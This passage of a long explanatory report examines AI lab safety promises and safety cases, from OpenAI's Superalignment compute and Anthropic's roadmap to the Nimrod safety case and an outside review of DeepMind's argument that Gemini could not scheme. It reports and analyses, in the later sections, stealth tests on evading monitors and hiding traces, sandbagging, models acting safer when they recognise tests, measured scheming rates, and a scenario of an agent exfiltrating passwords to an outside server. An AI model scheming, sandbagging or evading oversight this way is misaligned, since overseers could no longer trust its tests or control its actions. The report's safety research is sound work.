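| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI; no pass mark announced | Open |
| Anthropic: two experimental security projects, first phase | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Anthropic's own judgement | "Broadly achieved", 19 October |
| Anthropic: automated attacks on its own safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic; must find more than its bug bounties did | Declared met on 19 October |
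| Anthropic: company-wide security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Anthropic; "strong majority" of a list | Open |

#### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", compute being processing power. In a footnote, OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. This was an unusually good test of success because OpenAI's own judgement was not enough to pass it.

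The compute promise had no such test. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes one source as saying that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Half a dozen sources said that the team had received nothing close to 20%, and that leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, wrote publicly when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

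OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reports the company's explanation that it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. That could be a reasonable way to organise the work, but it doesn't explain the missing compute. OpenAI largely controlled how much compute the team received, so the shortfall differs from an ordinary misjudged schedule. The company may have made the promise sincerely and then put other demands first, or it may never have expected to keep it in full. Private estimates from July 2023 would help to show which is true, but none are public.

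The four-year deadline is seven months away. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

#### The research intern

The Superalignment plan relied on building an automated alignment researcher, and OpenAI is still pursuing something similar. In 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that the company was on course to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

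OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared that "according to our measurements" the company had met its goal of an AI research intern, meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' effort for each human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

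Success rates are better evidence of whether the goal was met. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, and found that success generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. An intern needs supervision too, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, which is quite likely correct. But OpenAI named no success rate or level of supervision that would have counted as a failure, so readers learn little from its declaring success in the month it had promised, even if they accept that the agents are useful.

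#### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* goes further by keeping a dated log of its goals and the company's verdicts on them, with an archive of older versions. Its best-supported verdict concerns red-teaming, or attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic compared an automated system with entrants to its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks. The test covered eight questions on each of three generations of its filters against biological-weapons requests. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, but it had named the test beforehand, and the result could have gone the other way. The test covered only one kind of safeguard, while the goal is titled "World-class internal red-teaming".

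The security projects are harder to judge. Anthropic had started them by 2 April, with a first deadline of 15 May. Ten days before that deadline, it moved the date to 30 September because it wanted to put the staff and resources into other security work. That may have been the safer choice, but the reason is specific and temporary, like those Buehler's students gave. A forecaster using a reference class would count the delay whatever the reason, since priorities change in most companies. In October Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the first project, a prototype of a highly secure research environment, but acknowledged that it had not focused on matching physical security.

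Anthropic also retired its goal of upholding Claude's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. It acknowledged that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely running an extra check on training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The data may have been clean, or the check may have been too weak to detect problems. Anthropic could find out by planting faulty examples and seeing whether the check detected them.

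By 19 October, the log listed goals that Anthropic had completed, postponed, dropped or retired, but none that it said it had failed. Some goals would be hard to fail. One, for example, is to publish by 15 January 2027 either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why the company decided against making one. The log is still useful because outsiders can see the changes and disagree with Anthropic's verdicts, which they could not do with Superalignment's compute budget.

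### When the forecast is too slow

Labs and forecasters have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of what AI would score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, but the best model scored 50%. The planning fallacy concerns work people plan to do themselves, so a lab can be too optimistic about its safeguards while underestimating how fast its models will improve.

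These two errors add up. If a lab expects safeguards in 18 months and a dangerous capability in 24, it appears to have six months to spare. But if the safeguards take six months longer than forecast and the capability arrives six months sooner, the capability comes six months before the safeguards. Anthropic's dates leave little room for such errors. In its roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. Its target date for company-wide security improvements is 1 July 2027.

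## What went wrong when other industries argued for their own safety?

AI labs have published arguments for the safety of their models for only a few years. British law has required safety cases for nuclear sites since 1965, and military regulations have required them for aircraft since 2002, so people in those industries have had longer to learn how safety cases fail. The best-known failure involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft.

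### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and seeped into a bay containing a very hot air duct. Engineers had created the danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Quite possibly, no part of the aircraft malfunctioned on the day.

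A safety case completed the year before should have identified this danger. It took nearly four years to write and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team approved BAE's work and carried out the third phase, with the defence company QinetiQ as its independent adviser.

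BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". It left hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ, whose customer was the project team, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

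The British military aviation regulator lists the main factual errors in *MASSC Issue 3*, its manual on safety cases.

| Subject | Claim in the safety case | Actual aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the bay | Detection and suppression systems were present | Neither existed |
| Hot-air duct | In use only while the engines started | In routine use throughout flights |
| Insulation on the hot pipes | Kept the surfaces cooler than the air inside | Had gaps, bare sections and worn areas |
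| Leaks from a fuel coupling | One per million flying hours | About one a fortnight among operational aircraft by 2006 |

The crews and mechanics who worked on Nimrods could probably have corrected several of these errors. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that none of the staff at the fleet's home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. BAE responded to the review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Even if the cause of the fire is never determined, anyone could have checked the claims in the table by looking at an aircraft or its maintenance records.

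Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but it was weaker than it sounds. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 16 years old when the safety case was finished. If the chance of such a fire somewhere in the fleet was 5% a year, the chance of going 16 years without one would still be 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or about 44%. A fleet with no such risk would be certain to have a clean record, so 16 years without a fire were only about 2.3 times as likely for a safe fleet as for one with a 5% annual risk.

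The assumption looks more like confirmation bias than motivated reasoning, since people could have believed it whether or not it suited them. But the Ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and an expensive hazard on an ageing aircraft would have been unwelcome. BAE's silence about the open hazards was deliberate, so it comes closer to strategic misrepresentation. Confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and misrepresentation may all have shaped the same document, and someone reading only that document could not have told them apart.

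### Trying to show that a system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believes that asking engineers to prove a system is safe causes much of the trouble. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people look for evidence that suits their goal and interpret it to fit. She proposed asking engineers to show that the system is unsafe instead, because they would then look in different places and read the same evidence differently.

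On the Nimrod, an engineer with the second goal might have started by listing every place where fuel could come near something hot. That list would have given them a reason to look inside the bay, ask mechanics how often the couplings leaked, and check whether the fire suppression system existed. BAE's engineers could have done the same, but they had less reason to, because the existing claims supported the conclusion they were supposed to reach.

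Writing a safety case late can make this worse. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, describes an "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is final. If they find a serious problem at that stage, the organisation must redesign the system, restrict its use or argue that the problem is acceptable. Arguing is usually the cheapest option. Kelly's example of such an argument begins "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...".

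The negotiation experiments by Babcock and colleagues partly support Leveson's proposal, since students who had to list the weaknesses in their own case made less biased predictions. But those students were arguing over a lawsuit. Leveson's approach also requires somebody to decide how much danger is acceptable, because no complex system is perfectly safe and engineers who look for danger will always find some. An engineer trying to prove danger may also exaggerate it.

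Many defenders of safety cases accept part of Leveson's criticism. Hawkins (2025) agrees in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that a good safety case must also examine why a system may be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want developers to search vigorously for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step in the argument, and to record each doubt and how they resolved it. Reviewers have since applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method, called Assurance 2.0, to an AI safety case. The method still aims to show that a system is safe, but it makes objections harder to ignore. That may not be enough, because Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

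### Fallacies in published safety arguments

The errors in the Nimrod safety case were mostly false statements about the aircraft. A safety case can also contain true statements that don't support its conclusion. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for this kind of faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. Two reviewers read each case independently, then met to agree on which of their objections were sound.

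| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Separate fallacies after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common problem in the first safety case was evidence that was irrelevant to the claim it was meant to support. For example, the safety case claimed there was enough direct evidence that the design of pilots' training was valid, and gave four supporting statements, but only one of them concerned validity. The other three were that various parts of the training had been specified, which would be equally true of bad training. The airspace case argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, without considering what happens when a controller in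 one region hands an aircraft over to another.

Only eight of the 45 fallacies in the final count appeared on both reviewers' lists. The overlap was small partly because reviewer A stopped marking one recurring error, while reviewer B marked it every time. Even so, it suggests that a single reviewer can miss many fallacies, and that a lab should not take one reviewer's approval as proof that an argument is sound.

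Greenwell and colleagues examined the arguments, not the systems, so finding a fallacy does not show that the airspace or the waste store was dangerous. Two of the three safety cases were preliminary, and the researchers chose all three partly because outsiders could follow them. The study therefore shows that such errors occur in professional work, but not how common they are.

They also listed 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. They left out wishful thinking, since nobody is likely to justify a claim in a safety case by saying they want it to be true. They also left out deliberate deception, on the assumption that safety arguments don't contain it, an assumption that looks doubtful after Nimrod. A reviewer who uses the list can catch a bad inference but will seldom learn why the author made it. If the author's wishes affected the choice of which tests to run or which hazards to list,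 the written argument may contain no fallacy.

### The defence of safety cases

Leveson's critics say that the alternatives have similar problems. Before 1974, British safety law consisted largely of specific rules that officials wrote in response to accidents. Officials concluded that they could not keep such rules up to date with new technology, and Parliament set goals instead and left operators to show how they would meet them. Offshore safety cases became compulsory after an explosion killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Peter Wilkinson, who helped build the British and Australian offshore regimes, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that rules alone would have fallen behind the industry and stifled new ideas, including ideas for improving safety.

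Leveson compared safety cases with the rules for American nuclear submarines. Wilkinson replies that rules suit submarines because one organisation runs a small number of similar designs, whereas oil platforms differ widely in design and ownership. Frontier AI resembles the platforms in this respect, because few people in 2022 could have written a useful rule for the AI agents that companies sell today.

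Prescriptive rules can also become paperwork, because a company can tick off each one without understanding the danger. Whoever writes the rules is also in effect promising that anyone who follows them will be safe, which is as hard to prove as a safety case. But a simple rule can be harder to argue around. If the Ministry had required fire suppression in every bay that contained both fuel lines and hot pipes, an inspector could have found the Nimrod's missing system in minutes. Wilkinson notes that the inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended using both rules and safety cases, and Britain and Australia do.

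Defenders of safety cases also blame failures like the Nimrod's on poor practice. Wilkinson calls the Nimrod safety case seriously flawed and says that a good regime depends on a regulator who challenges what operators write. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended that the military write them itself, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

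Poor practice is a less convincing explanation for a pattern of failures than for a single one. Haddon-Cave points out that witnesses at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already described similar problems on the railways. Consultants wrote the safety cases, companies treated them as a legal formality, and auditors checked the paperwork without asking whether the argument was any good. If people in different industries keep misusing the method in the same way, something about the method may encourage it.

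### Little evidence either way

Neither critics nor defenders of safety cases can point to good data on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson wrote that accident rates had been much higher in some industries that used them, such as offshore oil. Wilkinson answered that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures did not support the claim, but he acknowledged that it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes. He preferred the evidence in a 2003 review for the British regulator, which reported that some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before they had to write a safety case. However, the review covered perceived benefits and did not measure how many accidents were prevented.

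Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021) that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. All three work at the University of York, a centre of safety case research, so they had reason not to want this conclusion. They add that this does not show that safety cases fail, because researchers have rarely measured whether other safety methods work either. Better evidence is hard to get because companies seldom share their safety cases, and managers are unlikely to pay to develop the same system twice to compare methods.

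They also think it makes little sense to test whether safety cases have any effect at all. Writing one uses money and attention that could go to other safety work, so it almost certainly changes something. They propose comparing rival explanations of what it changes, including unfavourable ones. For example, writing a safety case might help engineers understand their system better, or it might mostly reassure them. If it improves understanding, engineers should often change the design while writing, whereas if it mostly reassures them, they should change little except the document.

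### How the method reached AI

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI grew quickly from 2024. Early proposals by Clymer and colleagues and by a group led by Buhl justified the idea partly by its use in other industries. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year and published outlines for particular risks, such as one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to the early proposals when they included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

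*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that the AI researchers borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the practice. It argues that if safety cases are used in AI because they worked elsewhere, the AI versions need to use the same techniques. Nobody has properly measured how well the original techniques work, which weakens the justification further. Habli also co-wrote the 2021 paper on this lack of evidence.

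Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In older industries, engineers are supposed to start a safety case during design and maintain it until the system is taken out of service. Most AI safety cases focus on the decision to deploy a finished model, and are based on testers not finding dangerous behaviour in it. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which engineers consider safe because of many decisions made during development, and not just because test flights ended without a crash.

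An AI safety case also risks arguing from ignorance here, a fallacy on Greenwell's list in which someone treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. The argument is sound if the search for contrary evidence was thorough enough.

Feakins and colleagues identify several other gaps:

- **Hazards.** Developers have no agreed list of the events that a safety case should cover. Some researchers include only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves out harms such as a chatbot's flattery worsening someone's mental health.
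- **Standards.** Carmakers can derive specific safety requirements from an international standard, but AI developers lack an equivalent and largely set their own.
- **Reasoning.** In one published outline, the authors support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack by citing evidence directly, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient.
- **Organisation.** Some AI researchers imply that a company's culture and training matter mainly for weaker systems. Feakins and colleagues suspect the opposite, and the failures at BAE, QinetiQ and the Ministry give some reason to agree.

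Some of this criticism is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues said they were focusing on deployment decisions, and later work covers development more fully. They also suggested that evaluators read a "risk case" beside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But Haddon-Cave's risk case was a single document about managing risk, whereas Clymer and colleagues wanted an opposing argument that the risks are unacceptable. The Ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence about whether such a counter-case would work.

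A longer safety case would not necessarily be less biased either. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a diagram whose top box states the goal that the AI system does not lead to catastrophe, with supporting claims and evidence below. Haddon-Cave warned that diagrams of this type can become self-fulfilling, because the people who write them start from the conclusion that the system is safe. Evidence from every stage of development would give reviewers more to check, but it would not by itself motivate the people writing the safety case to look for bad news.

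### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Aircraft engineers know many of the ways an aircraft can fail, and they have decades of accident reports and maintenance records. When BAE estimated fuel leaks at one per million flying hours, the Ministry could have compared that figure with the leaks its own mechanics had recorded. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by frontier AI, so a reviewer has little to check a lab's estimate against. Feakins and colleagues also doubt that many of the quantitative methods from older industries will work on systems this complex and unpredictable.

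An AI model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, whereas a fuel pipe leaks at the same rate whether or not anyone is inspecting it. And an aircraft type can stay in service for 40 years, while labs often replace their models within months, so experience with one model may not apply to the next. These differences make it easier for a lab to be wrong without finding out than it was for the Nimrod's engineers, who missed a fire hazard they could have seen and touched.

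AI developers have one advantage over engineers assessing an aircraft like the Nimrod, because they can put the same model through thousands of simulated emergencies. The engineers can't crash a thousand aircraft to learn how fires start.

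## What did outside reviewers find in Google DeepMind's safety case?

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues published Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They used simulated tasks to argue that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They concluded that the evidence supported much less than the safety case claimed, but they did not try to show that the model was dangerous.

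### The argument from inability

It is very hard to prove that a model has no harmful goals. Phuong and colleagues argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm even if it had such goals. Their argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a model with harmful goals would need both basic situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

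Situational awareness here means a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of its setting. Stealth means its ability to get around oversight. Phuong and colleagues had in mind the sabotage of code, of research, and of decisions that people make with a model's help.

They cited two earlier works as evidence that experts agree situational awareness is needed. To argue that exceptional stealth is also needed, they compared AI with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people.

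For the second premise, they used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes some of them. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent and can close more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system makes occasional checks and penalises violations. To score highly, the model must work out how the checks operate and exploit them. In one situational awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and the model can finish its task only by noticing the limit and changing the setting.

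The conclusion depends heavily on the claim that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed stealth and an independent 10% chance that they missed situational awareness. The chance that the model has what it needs is 1% (0.1 × 0.1) if severe harm requires both abilities, but 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) if either is enough.

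Phuong and colleagues listed many doubts about their own argument. A model might act too fast for its overseers, write code they cannot understand, or have more opportunities for sabotage than any employee. A company might watch its AI less closely than its staff to save money. The tests could be too narrow, and a model could do badly because the testers set it up poorly or because it was underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). The human comparison scores came from very few people, and the authors advised taking the scores "with a pinch of salt".

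Phuong and colleagues disclosed doubts about their safety case, most of which an author interested only in persuading readers would have left out. They still expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months. They did not estimate how likely each doubt was to be correct or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

### How the review worked

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for other safety-critical systems. Under this method, a safety case must set out each claim, its evidence, and why that evidence is sufficient. Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. The author can answer a defeater by narrowing the claim, finding more evidence or repairing the argument. If a doubt remains, the author has to assess the risk and explain why it is acceptable. The safety case is complete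 once no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion.

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues do not say what comments it made, if any.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, to avoid adopting one another's views. The team then worked out what the main claim covered and mapped how the model could cause harm. Two reviewers searched every step of the argument for defeaters, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Other members weighed the evidence, and the team finished by writing counter-cases, which are full arguments against the conclusion or one of its main steps. Following Leveson's advice, they set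 out to show that the system was unsafe.

### A claim without clear limits

In the diagram at the centre of its safety case, DeepMind claims that a given AI model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind is more cautious in the text, which is mostly about harm through scheming and, in the abstract, describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of it. A reader who saw only the diagram might think DeepMind had also ruled out accidents and misuse by people.

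Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm. In other work, DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore defined severe harm as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Without a fixed threshold, a developer could dismiss any critic's example as not severe enough.

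The safety case also did not clearly define the system it covered. It referred to "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Gmail and Search. It did not specify which tools the model could use or who would check its work. The outside reviewers described such a system themselves, listing eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and human reviewers. In their view, DeepMind had tested only the language model at the system's centre.

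### Whether severe harm requires stealth

The safety case included the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and its diagram labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues looked for this evidence and found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. This is one of the review's most useful findings, because anyone can check it by reading the safety case, and because the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth rests on that comparison.

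The reviewers also offered counterexamples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

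Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it doesn't meet their definition. CrowdStrike's loss does, and it contradicts the claim about humans as DeepMind worded it. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, because DeepMind assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

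But both incidents were accidents, so they are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a saboteur would need exceptional stealth. Suppose a company's checks catch 99% of dangerous changes. If its engineers make 100 such changes by mistake over several years, about one will get through and may cause an outage that makes the news. A saboteur who tries once still has only a 1% chance of success, and may lose their job if caught. The outage shows that the checks can fail, but not that they would probably fail against a particular saboteur.

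The accidents do show that one change can cause enormous damage before anyone reacts, so a saboteur might not need to stay hidden for long. An AI system that makes thousands of changes might also be able to try many times, especially if the people checking its work mistake each attempt for an ordinary bug.

The reviewers mention in passing what may be a better counterexample, the "Société Générale case". They presumably mean the French bank's loss of about €4.9 billion in 2008, after a trader deliberately hid unauthorised bets. The loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind could answer that anyone who deceived a bank for so long must have had top human-level stealth. The safety case does not define that term precisely, so it is hard to say whether this answer would be right.

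The reviewers also described how the setting could make up for abilities the model lacked. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests an AI agent but mistakenly gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent copies passwords to an outside server and sets up a base there. It has little need to work out where it is or evade the company's controls, because the researcher has already given it enough access. The reviewers called this moderately plausible without extra safeguards. They based that rating on group discussion, so it is less certain than their findings about the text.

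### What the tests supported

Two reviewers weighed the test results by the same comparison that a likelihood ratio makes, but gave their answers in words.

| Claim | Support from stealth tests | Support from situational awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good guide to the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in actual use | Weak | Weak |

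The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests the most informative. One requires the model to do something forbidden, remove the traces and avoid later detection. The other requires it to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. A very stealthy model should do well on both. Failure on the customer support test is less informative because a model could fail it by planning poorly.

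The reviewers thought the eleven situational awareness tests amounted to about three different ones. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it could not finish its task without editing a configuration file. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails every test, and that each failure is twice as likely if the model lacks situational awareness as if it has it. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that it lacks the ability by 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, while three would multiply them by only eight.

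The reviewers did not publish likelihood ratios because they found the numbers too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. They thought weighing the evidence had forced them to examine it from different angles, but found the outputs "not directly useful". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model could not assist serious cyberattacks, also found it hard to put a number on confidence. The reviewers' ratings of "moderate" and "weak" avoid false precision, but another pair of reviewers might reasonably have chosen different ratings.

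### Three counter-cases

In one counter-case, the reviewers argue that DeepMind's tests could not establish that the model lacked the two abilities. A model that recognised the tests could have failed them on purpose, and DeepMind took no steps to rule this out. The problem is partly circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the model lacks the kind of awareness DeepMind was testing for. The reviewers add that safety-critical industries often require a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure.

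Another counter-case concerns human oversight. The safety case did not say who would review the model's work, how fast they could intervene or who could shut it down. AI systems can produce more than people have time to check, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. People also tire of alerts and come to trust a system that is usually right. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

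The remaining counter-case is that testing the model is not enough to justify deploying it. The developer also has to show that the version in use is the one it tested, that the model could not have tampered with the testing software, and that someone has the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure. Feakins and colleagues made a similar complaint about AI safety cases in general.

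The first of these arguments weakens DeepMind's conclusion the most, because the second premise depends almost entirely on the tests. The other two are mostly about missing information. DeepMind may have had strong oversight and careful version control that Phuong and colleagues did not describe.

### The reviewers' own preferences

People who set out to show that a system is unsafe also have a preferred conclusion. Bloomfield helped invent Assurance 2.0, and one aim of the project was to find out whether outside review is valuable. The reviewers were assessing their own work when they concluded that outside review is valuable and that Assurance 2.0 had helped them find important problems.

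The reviewers published a list of 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case, and labelled ten of them as doubts that DeepMind had already noted there. They did not give that label to an eleventh, that DeepMind set a pass mark arbitrarily, although the safety case had described some thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". The new defeaters include some of the most serious, such as the mismatch between the broad claim and the narrower argument, and the possibility that the model's setting could supply abilities the model lacked.

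Assurance 2.0's contribution is less clear. Barrett and colleagues report that the six members noticed many of the problems when they first read the safety case and pooled their notes. They had studied the method the week before, so it may have helped them even at that stage. Six readers without it might have found much the same problems. Another team could test this by reviewing the same document with only a general instruction to find flaws.

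The reviewers' standard was also very demanding. They judged the safety case as support for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late March without a safety report. The safety case appeared in May, and a later document about the model cited it when stating that the model had not reached an alert threshold. But in September, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called the thresholds for misalignment exploratory and "intended for illustration only". If the safety case was only a research paper, its authors had less reason to describe Google's access controls or governance.

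The reviewers acknowledge that the safety case's gaps reflect the state of the field. If they would have rejected any safety case that relied mainly on behavioural tests, their overall verdict is weak evidence of how good this one was. Their specific findings are more informative, because a well-supported safety case would not have included nine near-identical tests or omitted promised examples.

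### How DeepMind has used the argument since

DeepMind used the argument again in November 2025, five months before the review appeared. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. It had solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests. DeepMind had still set no explicit rule for when such scores would make the risk unacceptable, so it could use low scores to reassure readers about a worrying result without being bound to stop a release at any particular high score. This makes the reviewers' strict standard easier to defend, at least for later uses of the argument.

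Outside evidence also supported DeepMind's conclusion. Testers found Gemini 3 Pro better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, but thought it unlikely that it could cause a catastrophe that way on its own. Their tests addressed sabotage more directly than an exercise in editing configuration files does.

Ten days before the date on the review, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduced a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, aimed at harm that is significant but not necessarily severe. Once a model reaches that level, DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. It will require a safety case only at higher levels, which concern a model's ability to accelerate or automate AI research. The change addresses part of the reviewers' complaint about lesser harms and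 internal use. DeepMind had been able to read a draft of the review, but nothing public shows that the draft influenced the policy.

By October 2026, DeepMind had broadened its safety assessments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long section on loss of control, with separate parts on the assessment's scope and key assumptions, both of which the reviewers had asked for. The report also assesses the model's alignment, including whether it cheats or oversteps its instructions, whereas the 2025 safety case had considered only what a model with harmful goals could do.

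*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios that gave them the opportunity, and in up to 8% when an automated auditor tried harder to provoke them. Scheming-related reasoning was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised that they were in a test and then usually behaved more safely, so the rate of misbehaviour could be higher outside tests.

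## How did Anthropic decide that its models could not automate research?

In February 2026 Anthropic had to argue that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not automate scientific research. Google DeepMind could point to tests that its model had failed, but most of Anthropic's own tests had become too easy to rule out this ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

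### Why the threshold matters

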